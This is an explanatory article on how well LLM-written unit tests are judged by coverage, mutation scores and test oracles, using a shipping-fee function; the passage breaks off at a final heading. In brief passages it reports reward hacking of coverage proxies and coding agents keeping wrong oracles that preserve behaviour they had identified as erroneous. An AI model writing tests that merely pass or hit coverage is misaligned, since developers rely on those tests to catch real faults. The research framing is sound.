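# Coverage and Correctness in Unit Tests Written by Large Language Models

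## What a unit test checks and what statement coverage counts

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program, usually a function or a class, and checks the result. Programmers keep unit tests next to the program and rerun them after each change, so that a test fails if the change breaks something. Writing them by hand is slow. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, cites surveys in which the work can take more than 15% of development time. Large language models, which produce text and code from written requests, now do much of this work, and a developer who receives a few hundred generated tests needs a way to tell whether they are good.

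Statement coverage, a common measure, is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during the tests. It takes little computation and is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure whether the tests check for the right results. A test can run every statement in a function and then compare the result with the wrong value. A 2023 study raised this concern about tests written by ChatGPT.

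### A call and an assertion

Chu and colleagues divide a unit test into a prefix, which sets up the inputs and calls the program, and an oracle, which encodes the expected behaviour. In the simplest tests, the prefix is a single call to the code under test, the function or module that the test checks. The oracle is usually an assertion, a statement that compares the actual result with an expected one and makes the test fail if the comparison does not hold.

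The example throughout is a small function that calculates shipping for an online shop. Shipping costs 5, but it is free for members and for orders of 100 or more.

```python
def fee(total, member):
    rate = 5
    if member:
        rate = 0
    if total >= 100:
        rate = 0
    return rate
```

The body has six statements, and this version does what the shop wants. A unit test for it might read:

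```python
def test_member_with_large_order():
    assert fee(100, True) == 0
```

The test calls `fee(100, True)`, which represents a member's order of exactly 100, and fails if `fee` returns anything other than 0.

### Where the expected value comes from

The expected value in that test, 0, comes from the shop's rule. The rule describes the intended behaviour, which is what the program should do. The implemented behaviour is what the code does. The two agree for this version of `fee`, but they would differ if a programmer wrote `total > 100` instead of `total >= 100`. A non-member would then pay 5 on an order of exactly 100. Someone who found the expected value by running that faulty version would write down 5, and the test would pass.

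A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues define a ground truth oracle, which always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. They add that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically had not supplied a way to check the outputs. A language model that writes a unit test writes both the input and the check on the output, so it needs a source for the expected value.

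Two sentences define the correct behavior of `fee`. Most real functions have no such definition, and people can disagree about what a program should do. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. It suggests letting whoever wrote a proposed code change decide.

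In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) sort oracles by what justifies their verdicts. An oracle based on the current code catches later changes in behaviour but cannot catch a bug that is already there. An oracle based on a specification, an explicit description of the intended behaviour, can catch an existing bug. A tester may also judge assertions against a reference implementation, a version of the program that the tester takes to be correct.

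A reference implementation is convenient because it gives an expected output for any input on which it runs to completion. The test generator in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) replaces the expected output that the model wrote with the reference's output. This removes the model's wrong answers but does not show that the input makes sense. The correct `fee`, for example, returns 5 for an order total of −20. The reference may also be wrong, so the paper reruns the finished tests on other accepted implementations and removes any test on which they disagree. It warns that accepted programs can share hidden defects. According to Mughal and Bilal, the strength of such an oracle depends on how independent the reference is, and agreement among several versions from the same model is the weakest case.

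### What coverage counts

Coverage requires no oracle at all. NIST's *Statement coverage*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes it as the simplest of the coverage criteria. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic syllabus of an international certification body for software testers, defines it as

$$\text{statement coverage} = \frac{\text{statements that the tests run}}{\text{executable statements in the code}} \times 100\%.$$

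Neither quantity involves an expected value. The call `fee(100, True)` sets `rate` to 5, finds that the customer is a member and sets it to 0, finds that the total is at least 100 and sets it to 0 again, then returns it. All six statements have run. What the test does with the answer makes no difference:

| Body of the test | Result on the correct `fee` | Statements run |
|---|---|---|
| `assert fee(100, True) == 0` | passes | 6 of 6 |
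| `assert fee(100, True) == 5` | fails | 6 of 6 |
| `fee(100, True)` | passes | 6 of 6 |

Coverage is 100% each time because it depends on the calls the tests make, not on the values they expect back. The statements in `fee` have already run by the time the assertion compares the two numbers. Three Google engineers, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), write that coverage guarantees that a test executed a line, but not that the test checked it correctly. Tests with no assertions also occur in professional work. Fowler (2004), in *Assertion Free Testing*, repeats a second-hand story about a software consultancy that proudly showed its client a passing suite of such tests for every public method.

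Branch coverage is a similar but stricter measure. It counts the ways execution can go from one statement to another, such as the true and false outcomes of an `if`. The two `if` statements in `fee` have four outcomes, and `fee(100, True)` takes only the two true ones, or 50%. (ISTQB's definition also counts unconditional steps, which would change the figure.) Tools may combine statement and branch coverage into one percentage. According to *Branch coverage measurement*, part of the manual for the Python tool coverage.py, its percentage counts both lines and branch destinations. This call runs all six statements in the body and takes two of the four outcomes, so it would score 8 out of 10, or 80%.

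A second call, `fee(50, False)`, takes the two false outcomes and completes the branch coverage. Full branch coverage implies full statement coverage, but not the reverse. Neither measure depends on the expected values. A suite that asserts that `fee(100, True)` is 5 and `fee(50, False)` is 0 reaches 100% on both measures, even though both expected values are wrong.

Both measures also fail to detect missing code, which ISTQB calls a defect of omission. Suppose the programmer forgot the rule about members. The function would have four statements, and the single call `fee(100, False)` would run them all. Statement coverage would again be 100%, but every member with a small order would wrongly pay 5.

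An expected value can change coverage in one way. In common test frameworks, a failing assertion ends its test, so later calls in that test do not run. Suppose a test first asserts `fee(50, True) == 5`, which is wrong, and then asserts `fee(100, False) == 0`. The first call runs five of the six statements, but its assertion fails and the test stops at 83% coverage. If the first expected value were correct, the second call would also run and raise coverage to 100%.

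Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure*, measured how often a failed assertion ends a test early in 207 versions of six open-source Java projects. Of 471 failed tests, 90 (19.1%) had stopped early at an assertion. When the researchers made such tests continue, either by catching each failure or by splitting the test into pieces with one assertion each, line or branch coverage rose in 55% of the versions they compared. Stopping early can lower coverage only when a failed test has more code to run, so it doesn't affect a test with one call and one assertion.

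The choice of which tests to count can matter more. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, compute line coverage from passing tests only, so the test that asserts 5 would contribute nothing. But a test passes when its assertions match the implemented behaviour. If `fee` wrongly returned 5 for this order, the same test would pass and its coverage would count.

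### Incorrect assertions and weak assertions

Coverage misses two kinds of defect in assertions. An incorrect assertion, such as `fee(100, True) == 5`, contradicts the intended behaviour. A weak assertion is true of the intended behaviour but also holds for many faulty versions of the program. For example, `fee(100, True) != 5` is weak because a function that wrongly charges the customer 50 also satisfies it.

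An incorrect assertion produces a false alarm on correct code. Someone then has to work out whether the test or the program is at fault, and may wrongly blame the program and change `fee` so that members pay 5. A weak assertion causes no trouble at first, but the test can still pass after somebody breaks the function, so the fault is missed.

Barr and colleagues formalize this. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. The assertion `!= 5` is complete but unsound. The assertion `== 5` is neither, since it rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one. An incorrect assertion can therefore also hide a fault when the code makes the same mistake.

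Weak assertions in generated tests are often easy to recognise. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild programs from scratch, gives several examples. One test requests a program's help text and checks only that the program exits normally. Another checks only for an asterisk anywhere in the output. A third wraps its assertion in an error handler that discards every failure, so it passes whatever the program outputs.

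### Mutants

Testers measure the weakness of a test suite by deliberately inserting faults into the program. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small fault, and a test kills the mutant by failing on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test kills. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) states that the method assumes that programmers write nearly correct programs and that tests which reveal simple errors also tend to uncover more complex ones.

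Here are six mutants of `fee`, with the result of the original test on each:

| Change to `fee` | `fee(100, True)` returns | Does `== 0` kill it? |
|---|---|---|
| `rate = 5` becomes `rate = 6` | 0 | no |
| `if member` becomes `if not member` | 0 | no |
| first `rate = 0` becomes `rate = 1` | 0 | no |
| `total >= 100` becomes `total > 100` | 0 | no |
| `total >= 100` becomes `total < 100` | 0 | no |
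| second `rate = 0` becomes `rate = 1` | 1 | yes |

The test has a correct assertion, an exact expected value and 100% statement coverage, but it detects only one of six mutants. It calls `fee(100, True)`, a member's order of 100, which qualifies for free shipping under both the membership rule and the order-size rule. If one rule breaks, the other still makes shipping free and the test passes. Adding `fee(50, False) == 5` completes the branch coverage and raises the mutation score to four in six. Detecting the last two mutants requires `fee(50, True) == 0` and `fee(100, False) == 0`, which test each rule separately.

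Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, cannot be killed because they return the same answer as the original code for every input. For example, if the second `if` in `fee` becomes `elif`, the function skips the check on the total for members, but they already pay nothing, so no order's fee changes. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) leaves such mutants out of the denominator of the mutation score, but finding them all is hard, and a score of 100% is usually unattainable in practice.

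Mutation scores do not detect incorrect assertions either. The assertion `fee(100, True) == 5` fails on all six mutants in the table, which would be a perfect score if the assertion did not also fail on the original program. The score is meaningful only for tests that pass on the original program, and that program may itself be wrong.

Pasternak and colleagues report both measures for current coding agents. They removed the human tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. They also replaced each function body with a stub that does nothing useful and called a test vacuous if it still passed.

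| Author of the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Vacuous tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| Cursor | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% |
| Codex | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| Human developers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% |

The agents' suites had higher coverage and mutation scores than the human suites. Claude Code had the highest coverage but also the largest share of vacuous tests. The vacuous-test figures are slightly approximate because some stubs return a default value. For example, a stub of `fee` that returned 0 would let the correct test pass, and the test would be counted as vacuous. All three columns use the existing code as the standard, so they don't measure whether the expected values are right. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 of Codex's runs directly and found 75 (11.1%) in which the agent had kept a bad oracle, in some cases by preserving behaviour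 it had identified as erroneous.

### Coverage as a proxy metric

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of their real goal because it is easier to compute. Coverage is a proxy for how well a test suite would catch faults. It is most dependable when it is low, because low coverage guarantees that large areas of a product go untested, as Arguelles and colleagues note. How well high coverage predicts fault detection is a harder, empirical question.

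Proxies tend to become less reliable measures once people optimise for them. Google's *Testing Overview* describes teams that set a minimum of 80% coverage, which engineers then treat as a ceiling. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, connect this with reward hacking, in which an optimiser raises a proxy reward without improving the true objective. Automated test generators were optimising coverage long before language models existed, and Chu and colleagues observe that a coverage objective does not directly encode what the program is for. A generator that maximises statement coverage can stop after one call to `fee`, and its score is the same whether its assertion expects 0 or 5.

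## The 2023 study that raised the concern

In *Unit Test Generation using Generative AI*, Bhatia, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared Python unit tests generated by ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with those generated by Pynguin, a search-based tool. Pynguin builds many candidate tests, keeps and varies those that score well on a measure such as coverage, and repeats the process. The paper first appeared in 2023 but is dated 2024, the year of its conference.

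The two tools reached broadly similar coverage, but between 28% and 58% of ChatGPT's assertions were incorrect, depending on the kind of code. The researchers ended by raising the concern that ChatGPT "may prioritize coverage over the accuracy of the generated assertions". This is a guess at the cause of the measured error rates, and the study had no way to test it.

### Modules and prompts

The researchers took one file, or module, from each of 109 open-source projects. Sixty modules had up to 100 lines and 49 had 100 to 300. The researchers favoured modules with complicated control flow, many functions and many links to other files, and avoided projects that use compiled libraries such as NumPy, which Pynguin handles poorly. They then sorted the modules by structure. Of the longer ones, 6 were scripts with no functions or classes, 20 consisted of functions and 23 of classes.

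Pynguin produced no tests for the scripts because they contain nothing it can call. ChatGPT rewrote each script as a set of functions and wrote tests for those functions.

The researchers gave ChatGPT the whole module and asked in one sentence for tests covering "all the edge cases", without mentioning statement coverage. They ran the tests, then sent a new prompt that listed the statements the tests had missed and asked for better coverage. They repeated this until coverage stopped rising, which took at most five rounds.

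For the `fee` function, a first test suite that called only `fee(50, False)` would miss both `rate = 0` statements. The next prompt would list those two lines, and ChatGPT could cover both by adding a test that calls `fee(100, True)`, regardless of the result the test expected.

### How far coverage rose

The paper contains two sets of first-round figures for the longer modules, one in the comparison with Pynguin and one in the account of the repeated prompts:

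| Code | ChatGPT, round 1 | ChatGPT, round 5 | ChatGPT, round 1, in the Pynguin comparison | Pynguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 56.83% | 56.83% | – | – |
| Functions | 63.6% | 90.5% | 77.44% | 88.77% |
| Classes | 72.45% | 87.7% | 77.4% | 79.6% |

The two round-1 columns should match, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. For function-based code, repeated prompting raised coverage by about 27 points from the lower round-1 figure, or about 13 from the higher one. For class-based code, the gains were about 15 and 10 points. Coverage rose in either case, but the size of the gain for function-based code is uncertain by a factor of two.

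The study also provides only limited evidence that the tools performed alike. For function-based code, Pynguin was 11 points ahead. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.169), but a test on only 20 modules can easily miss a real difference. On the shorter modules with functions or classes, both tools averaged over 90%.

The tools tended to miss different statements. On average, at least one tool missed about 50 statements in a module, but both missed only about 18 of these. Bhatia and colleagues therefore suggested combining the tools.

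### How many assertions stated a wrong result

Once coverage stopped rising, the researchers checked ChatGPT's assertions in the tests that compiled. They reasoned that well-established public projects must already work as intended, so an assertion that failed on the projects' code had to be wrong.

They sorted the failures by cause. The actual result did not match the expected one in 87% of the failures for scripts, 78% for functions and 71% for classes. Runtime errors, in which the code crashed before the check could finish, made up 13%, 19% and 25%, respectively. In the few remaining cases, the code did not raise an error that the test checked for.

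Multiplying these shares by the overall failure rates gives only a rough breakdown of all assertions, because the published percentages are averages.

| Share of all assertions | Scripts, as rewritten | Functions | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, as reported | 57.75% | 39.4% | 27.67% |
| Wrong expected result | 50.2% | 30.9% | 19.6% |
| Expected error did not occur | 0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Runtime error | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |

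About half of the assertions for scripts had the wrong expected result, compared with just under a third for functions and a fifth for classes. The reported totals are higher because they include crashes, which may come from a badly set-up call rather than a wrong expected result. Crashes were about equally common in all three kinds of code, so almost all of the difference between them comes from wrong expected results.

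The researchers assumed that the projects' code was correct, which can distort these figures in both directions. Where a project had a bug, they would have counted a correct assertion as incorrect and an assertion that copied the bug as correct. Such cases may be uncommon in widely used projects, so the figures for functions and classes are reasonable estimates.

The figure for scripts is much less reliable. Those tests ran against ChatGPT's own rewritten code, which no one had used or tested before, and the researchers left checking whether it preserved the original behaviour to future work. A failed assertion could mean that either the test or the rewritten function was wrong. Also, only six of the longer modules were scripts.

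### Did ChatGPT put coverage ahead of accuracy?

Taken literally, the researchers' suggestion is that pursuing coverage made the assertions worse, so a prompt that did not ask for coverage would have produced fewer mistakes. But ChatGPT might have made the same mistakes under any prompt, and they may have gone uncorrected because the procedure checked only coverage. A developer should change the prompt if asking for coverage causes the mistakes, but if the procedure only fails to catch them, the developer needs a separate check on the assertions, whatever the prompt.

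The study measured correctness only once, after the last round, so it cannot show whether the error rate rose after the coverage prompts. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 20 assertions in the first round, 8 of them wrong, and later added 10 more, 4 of them wrong. The error rate would be 40% throughout, and the coverage prompts would have done no harm. If instead only 2 of the first 20 were wrong but all 10 of the later ones were, the final rate would still be 40%, even though the error rate had risen from 10% in the first round to 100% among the assertions added after the coverage prompts.

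The researchers also did not try prompts without a coverage goal. They told ChatGPT which statements its tests had missed but not which assertions had failed, so it had no chance to correct them. A model that strongly prioritized accuracy could have produced the same results.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 could not reliably work out a program's output by reading the code. Finding an input that runs a statement is often easier than predicting the result. The model only has to work out that the total must be at least 100 to run the second `rate = 0` in `fee`, but it has to follow every statement that affects `rate`, including any that come later, to predict what the function returns.

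*TESTEVAL* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap in a benchmark of 210 programs that solve programming puzzles. Tests by GPT-3.5 Turbo covered 96.27% of lines, but only 40.40% of the tests had correct assertions. The newer GPT-4o reached 98.65% coverage, with 52.99% of its tests correct. For 12 of 16 models, asking for a test that covered a particular line improved the chance of covering it by no more than 5% compared with tests written without that instruction. A model that responds so little to a coverage target seems unlikely to be giving up much accuracy to meet it. However, ChatGPT did respond in the 2023 study, where it received a list of everything it had missed.

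A third possible explanation is that nothing filtered out the faulty tests, though this explains only why the mistakes remained, not why ChatGPT made them. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) gave three later models up to five rounds to repair their tests using error messages, but about 43% of the tests still failed to compile or pass. Every prompt in that study asked for 100% coverage too, so it cannot show what that request contributed to the failures.

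### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the coverage request and the feedback independently. The same model would write the same number of tests for the same modules under two prompts that differ only in a sentence asking for full statement coverage. In later rounds, one group would receive a list of missed statements and the other would only be asked for more tests. Half of the runs in each group would also receive a list of failed assertions. The number of tests has to stay the same because a longer suite may reach more difficult code.

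After every round, the researchers would check every assertion against a reference implementation that the model had not seen. They would then ask the same model, in a new conversation, only what each call in the finished tests should return. This step is needed because coverage prompts may steer the model towards code whose results are hard to predict, which would raise the error rate even if the prompts did not make the model less accurate on code of equal difficulty.

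| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The coverage request makes the model less careful | More errors with the request, and fewer when the model predicts the same calls in a new conversation |
| The coverage request leads to harder code | More errors with the request, and just as many in the new conversation |
| The model cannot reliably predict outputs | Many errors under every prompt, and in the new conversation |
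| Nothing filters the mistakes | Similar errors at first, then a fall only where the model learns which assertions failed |

More than one of these could be true. The experiment would show how much each contributes.

### Later experiments on the coverage request

Later studies that used parts of this design give little support to the idea that asking for coverage makes assertions worse, but they are too small or too indirect to rule out a modest effect.

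Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *MultiFileTest*, made the most direct comparison. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to write tests for 20 Python projects. Their prompt included separate instructions to make the tests compile, to get correct results and to "achieve the highest coverage rate", and they removed these one at a time. They counted a test as correct if it passed on the project's code. Because a single missing import can make a whole file of tests fail, they also repaired such mechanical errors by hand, leaving the assertions alone, and measured again. These are the results after the repairs:

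| Prompt | Correct tests | Line coverage | Tests per project | Incorrect tests per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All instructions | 74% | 65% | 12.60 | 3.30 |
| Without the coverage instruction | 68% | 66% | 9.80 | 3.05 |
| Without the correctness instruction | 76% | 69% | 12.75 | 2.85 |

Removing the coverage instruction lowered correctness, whereas a trade-off between coverage and correctness would have raised it. Correctness also fell before the repairs, from 47% to 43%. The instruction mainly affected how much the model wrote. With it, GPT-4 Turbo produced about two and a half more correct tests per project and almost the same number of incorrect ones, but coverage was no higher.

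Without the correctness instruction, the share of correct tests before repairs fell from 47% to 33%, but the share after repairs did not fall. The instruction seems to have helped the model avoid slips such as missing imports, but not to have improved its expected values. This fits the view that the model was limited by what it could work out.

The sample is small, with about 250 tests written with the coverage instruction and 200 without. Even if every test were independent, a six-point difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance. The result is no reason to think that asking for coverage improves accuracy, but it does make a large harmful effect unlikely, at least for this model.

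*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared four whole prompts using ten configurations of recent models, each on 100 Python classes. Three of the prompts asked for high or full coverage. The fourth asked only for comprehensive tests of every method, and it produced the most usable suites. With that prompt, 57.1% of suites ran to completion under mutation testing, compared with 48.8% to 52.1% for the others. Leaving out the coverage target had little effect on coverage, since median line coverage was 100% with every prompt.

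This result may not be evidence against coverage requests, because the prompts also differed in style and in length, from 18 lines to 77. Many of the failures were import errors, which are unrelated to expected values. The pattern also varied between models. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking produced 74 usable suites from a prompt that demanded full line and branch coverage, and 57 from the prompt with no target.

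Two studies from related areas suggest that the effect of pushing a model for more coverage depends on the task. *Iterative LLM-Based Assertion Generation Using Syntax-Semantic Representations for Functional Coverage-Guided Verification* (2026) covers assertions about circuit designs and includes the round-by-round measurement that the 2023 study lacked. As the model received lists of features it had not yet covered, the share of assertions that passed a formal check rose sharply at first and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to the later targets being harder and vaguely specified, which supports the idea that pursuing coverage can raise the error rate by leading the model to harder material.

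In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the pressure for coverage during training instead of in a prompt. They trained a small model with a penalty for wrong expected values and a reward for coverage when a test passed. They then increased the reward for reaching rarely run branches. The share of tests with a wrong expected value rose from 24.36% to 26.87% on one benchmark and fell from 27.50% to 18.92% on another. Branch coverage improved on both.

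The material a model is given for working out expected values may matter more than whether it has a coverage target. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) collected faulty programs whose existing tests had missed the fault, then used GPT-4.1 nano to write more tests. The model received either the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked or the task description with the untested requirements marked. Across 88 HumanEval+ benchmark tasks, the tests guided by code used an input that exposed the fault in 54 cases but caught it, by failing on the faulty program and passing on a correct one, in only 16. The tests guided by requirements exposed the fault in 81 cases and caught it in 43.

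In the other 38 cases in each condition, the model found an input that exposed the fault but wrote an assertion that did not catch it. These cases made up 70% of the exposed faults under code guidance and 47% under requirement guidance. But the model with the coverage target also read the faulty code and could have taken its expected values from there, so the comparison cannot separate the influence of the target from that of the code.

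## How coverage-driven generation treats an incorrect assertion

The 2023 study did nothing about failed assertions, but most later tools run each new test and keep it only if it passes. This filter removes incorrect assertions when the code under test is correct, but if the code has a fault, it removes assertions that would expose the fault and keeps those that match the faulty behavior.

### The generation loop

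Coverage-driven tools differ in detail, but most repeat these steps:

1. Run the existing tests and record which statements they miss.
2. Show the model the code with the missed lines marked, and ask for a test that runs them.
3. Compile or load the new test and run it.
4. If the test fails, discard it or return it to the model with the error message.
5. If the test passes, measure coverage again and keep the test if coverage has risen.
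6. Stop when coverage reaches a target or the attempts run out.

Step 4 compares the assertion with the implemented behaviour, and step 5 ignores the assertion. No step checks the intended behaviour.

*CoverUp* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024) describes a Python tool that follows this loop closely. CoverUp divides each source file into pieces, usually single functions, and shows the model one piece at a time. It saves each test that passes and raises line or branch coverage. If a test fails, CoverUp sends the model the error message and asks it to correct the test.

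In one example, a test expected a string to have length 11, but the code returned 13, and the error message contained both numbers. Because the model is asked to correct the test, it can satisfy the request by replacing 11 with 13, even if 11 is right. Follow-up messages of all kinds, including requests for more coverage, accounted for nearly 40% of CoverUp's successful tests.

Meta's TestGen-LLM has no such repair step. It keeps only tests that build, pass and raise coverage, and sends them to an engineer for approval. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, present this as a guard against hallucination, since engineers see only tests that are guaranteed to be an improvement. The guarantee covers only what the tool measures. If the code is wrong, a test with a wrong expected value can still pass, and the engineer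 has to notice the mistake.

ChaCo works on pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before merging. It looks for changed lines that the existing tests do not run. Zhou, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Change And Cover*, assume that the pull request has no bugs and leave the search for bugs to other tools. They found that a test that fails but adds coverage is often correct except for its oracle. ChaCo uses a separate prompt for these tests to have the model fix the error without losing the coverage.

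| Tool | What a test must do | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM | Build, pass, raise coverage and get an engineer's approval | The tool discards it |
| CoverUp | Pass on repeated runs and raise line or branch coverage | The model tries to repair it |
| ChaCo | Pass and run a changed line that other tests miss, before a developer reviews it | The model tries to repair it, for up to three rounds |

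The list of missed lines in step 2 does not help every model. In *TestDecision*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models write five tests, one at a time, for each of 3,909 Python functions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the strongest of the three, reached 52.3% line coverage with the list and 52.4% without it. Only about 16% of its tests ran successfully in either case, so a tool built on such a model would rely heavily on filtering and repair.

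### When the code is correct

Suppose the model writes the incorrect assertion `fee(100, True) == 5` for the correct version of `fee`. Neither TestGen-LLM nor CoverUp would keep it. TestGen-LLM would discard the failing test. CoverUp would report to the model that 0 does not equal 5, and the model would probably change the expected value to 0.

The same reasoning applies to any deterministic function. If the code behaves as intended on every input in a test, an assertion that passes must agree with the intended behaviour. Bhatia and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect when it failed on the project's own code, so a filter that keeps only passing assertions would have removed every one they counted as incorrect.

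An incorrect assertion can pass by chance when the code being tested has random results. CoverUp once generated a test for a function that picks a random blood type. The test's list of valid types contained "0+" and "0-", written with a zero, where the code used the letter O, so the test failed only when the function picked "O+" or "O-". CoverUp runs each new test several times to make such failures more likely to appear.

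The main purpose of coverage-driven tools is regression testing, which catches faults that later changes introduce into working code. The strongest defence of these tools is that a mature, widely used library usually already behaves as intended, and a tool can record that behaviour cheaply. ChaCo brought about 30% of 145 pull requests to full coverage of their changed lines, at an average cost of $0.11 each. The researchers submitted 12 of its tests to the projects, whose developers merged eight.

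Weak assertions pass easily, so the filter does not remove them. Human reviewers rated a sample of ChaCo's tests 4.53 out of 5 for their likely value in catching faults, but noted that some had "no oracle" or checked only that a result existed.

The coverage requirement can also exclude good tests. Once a suite contains `fee(100, True) == 0`, a tool that measures only statement coverage would reject `fee(50, True) == 0` and `fee(100, False) == 0`, which each check one free-shipping rule on its own.

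Filtering also wastes many attempts. ChaCo generated 2,258 tests, of which 605 passed. CoverUp rejects every test function in a response if any one of them fails, so it can lose correct tests. This waste costs money and reduces coverage, but it does not make the final suite incorrect.

### When the code is faulty

The faulty version of `fee` uses `total > 100`, so it wrongly charges a non-member 5 on an order of exactly 100.

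Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify a test by running it on both the faulty code and the corrected code. A fault-revealing test fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code. A fault-enforcing test does the opposite. A weak test passes on both, and an invalid test fails on both. Here is one of each for `fee`:

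| Assertion in the test | Faulty code | Corrected code | Class | Statements run on faulty code | Pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(100, False) == 0` | fails | passes | fault-revealing | 4 of 6 | rejects |
| `fee(100, False) == 5` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing | 4 of 6 | keeps |
| `fee(150, False) == 0` | passes | passes | weak | 5 of 6 | keeps |
| `fee(20, False) == 0` | fails | fails | invalid | 4 of 6 | rejects |

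The fault-revealing and fault-enforcing tests make the same call, so their coverage is identical. The pass filter separates them, and it keeps the wrong one. No fault-revealing test can get through, because failing on the faulty code is part of the definition. (The weak test here has an exact and correct assertion. It is weak only because an order of 150 does not trigger this fault.)

The repair step can turn a correct assertion that fails into an incorrect one that passes. Suppose a tool starts with no tests, and the model correctly writes `fee(100, False) == 0`. The test fails with an error message that 5 does not equal 0, so the model changes the expected value to 5. The tool keeps the revised test because it passes and raises coverage from zero to four statements.

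The next prompt lists the two `rate = 0` lines as uncovered. The model adds `fee(150, True) == 0`, which runs both, and the loop stops at 100% statement coverage. Every test passes, but only because the code overcharges some customers. When a programmer corrects the comparison, a test will fail even though the code is now right.

A tool that discards failing tests without repairing them is less likely to create a fault-enforcing test this way, but it still loses the fault-revealing one. The coverage requirement sometimes blocks a fault-enforcing test by chance. For example, if the suite already contained `fee(20, False) == 5`, `fee(100, False) == 5` would run the same four statements of the faulty code and add no coverage.

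ChaCo's tests uncovered bugs in SciPy, a scientific computing library, but the pass filter did not find them. In one case, a test passed in ChaCo's environment, but when SciPy's own checks ran it with other array libraries, the function under test failed with two of them. If the test had failed in ChaCo's environment, ChaCo would have tried to repair or discard it.

### How faulty code affects the model's first answer

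A fault-enforcing test can arise without any repair, because the model may take the test's expected value from the faulty code. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models a task description, a correct or faulty program, or both. The tasks came from three benchmarks of short programming problems, and the researchers did not filter or repair the generated tests.

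These are averages over the three benchmarks. Only correct tests count toward coverage and detected faults, and the faults come from one incorrect solution for each task.

| What the model received | Correct tests | Line coverage | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 96.8% | 47.4% |
| Description only | 72.4% | 95.5% | 40.6% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 86.5% | 38.1% |
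| Correct code only | 62.3% | 93.3% | 35.5% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 87.2% | 23.3% |

When the prompt included a description, replacing correct code with faulty code lowered the share of correct tests by about 27 percentage points. Coverage fell by only 10 points, so a developer watching coverage would have seen little of the damage. Adding the description to a prompt with faulty code barely changed the share of correct tests. Leaving out the faulty code worked much better.

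Some of the additional errors matched the faulty behaviour. When the models saw only faulty code, 34.8% of their tests passed on that code, compared with 26.3% of the tests they wrote from correct code. Huang and colleagues treat these passing tests as having adopted the faulty behaviour, but some must be weak tests on inputs that the fault does not affect. The increase is therefore better evidence of adoption than either percentage alone. A pass filter would have rejected about two thirds of the tests written from faulty code, and the outcome for those tests would have depended on the repair step.

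Huang and colleagues also tested models on 41 tasks from real Python projects. Models that saw the faulty version detected 7.1% of the bugs, compared with 13.5% for those that saw the corrected version, a reduction of 47%. That comparison counts a model's tests for a task only if all of them are correct. If each correct test counts separately, the rates are 31.0% and 35.3%, a much smaller difference. The sample is selective because the researchers started with 993 tasks and kept only those for which at least one prompt had produced correct tests.

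Among the models in this study, which date from 2023 and 2024, coding skill was not strongly connected with how much faulty code skewed a model's tests, so a model that writes better code may not write more independent tests. A later study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, cited by Charoosaei and colleagues, also found that tests generated from faulty code detected fewer faults, about 14% compared with 25%.

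Models do not always generate tests that match the code they are given. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) made small changes to Java and Python programs and evaluated generated tests on 22,374 variants. Some changes altered what the program did, for example by ending a loop one step early or swapping two arguments. Many of the tests for these altered programs still matched the original behaviour. The models may have based these tests on a similar program in their training data or on the purpose suggested by names in the code.

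Whether such a test is useful depends on why the code changed. If `total > 100` is a mistake, a test that still expects free shipping at exactly 100 reveals the bug, and the pass filter wrongly rejects it. If the shop has changed its rule so that only orders above 100 qualify, the test is out of date and the filter correctly rejects it. The code, the test and the error message are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires information about the intended behaviour.

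### What the filters reject

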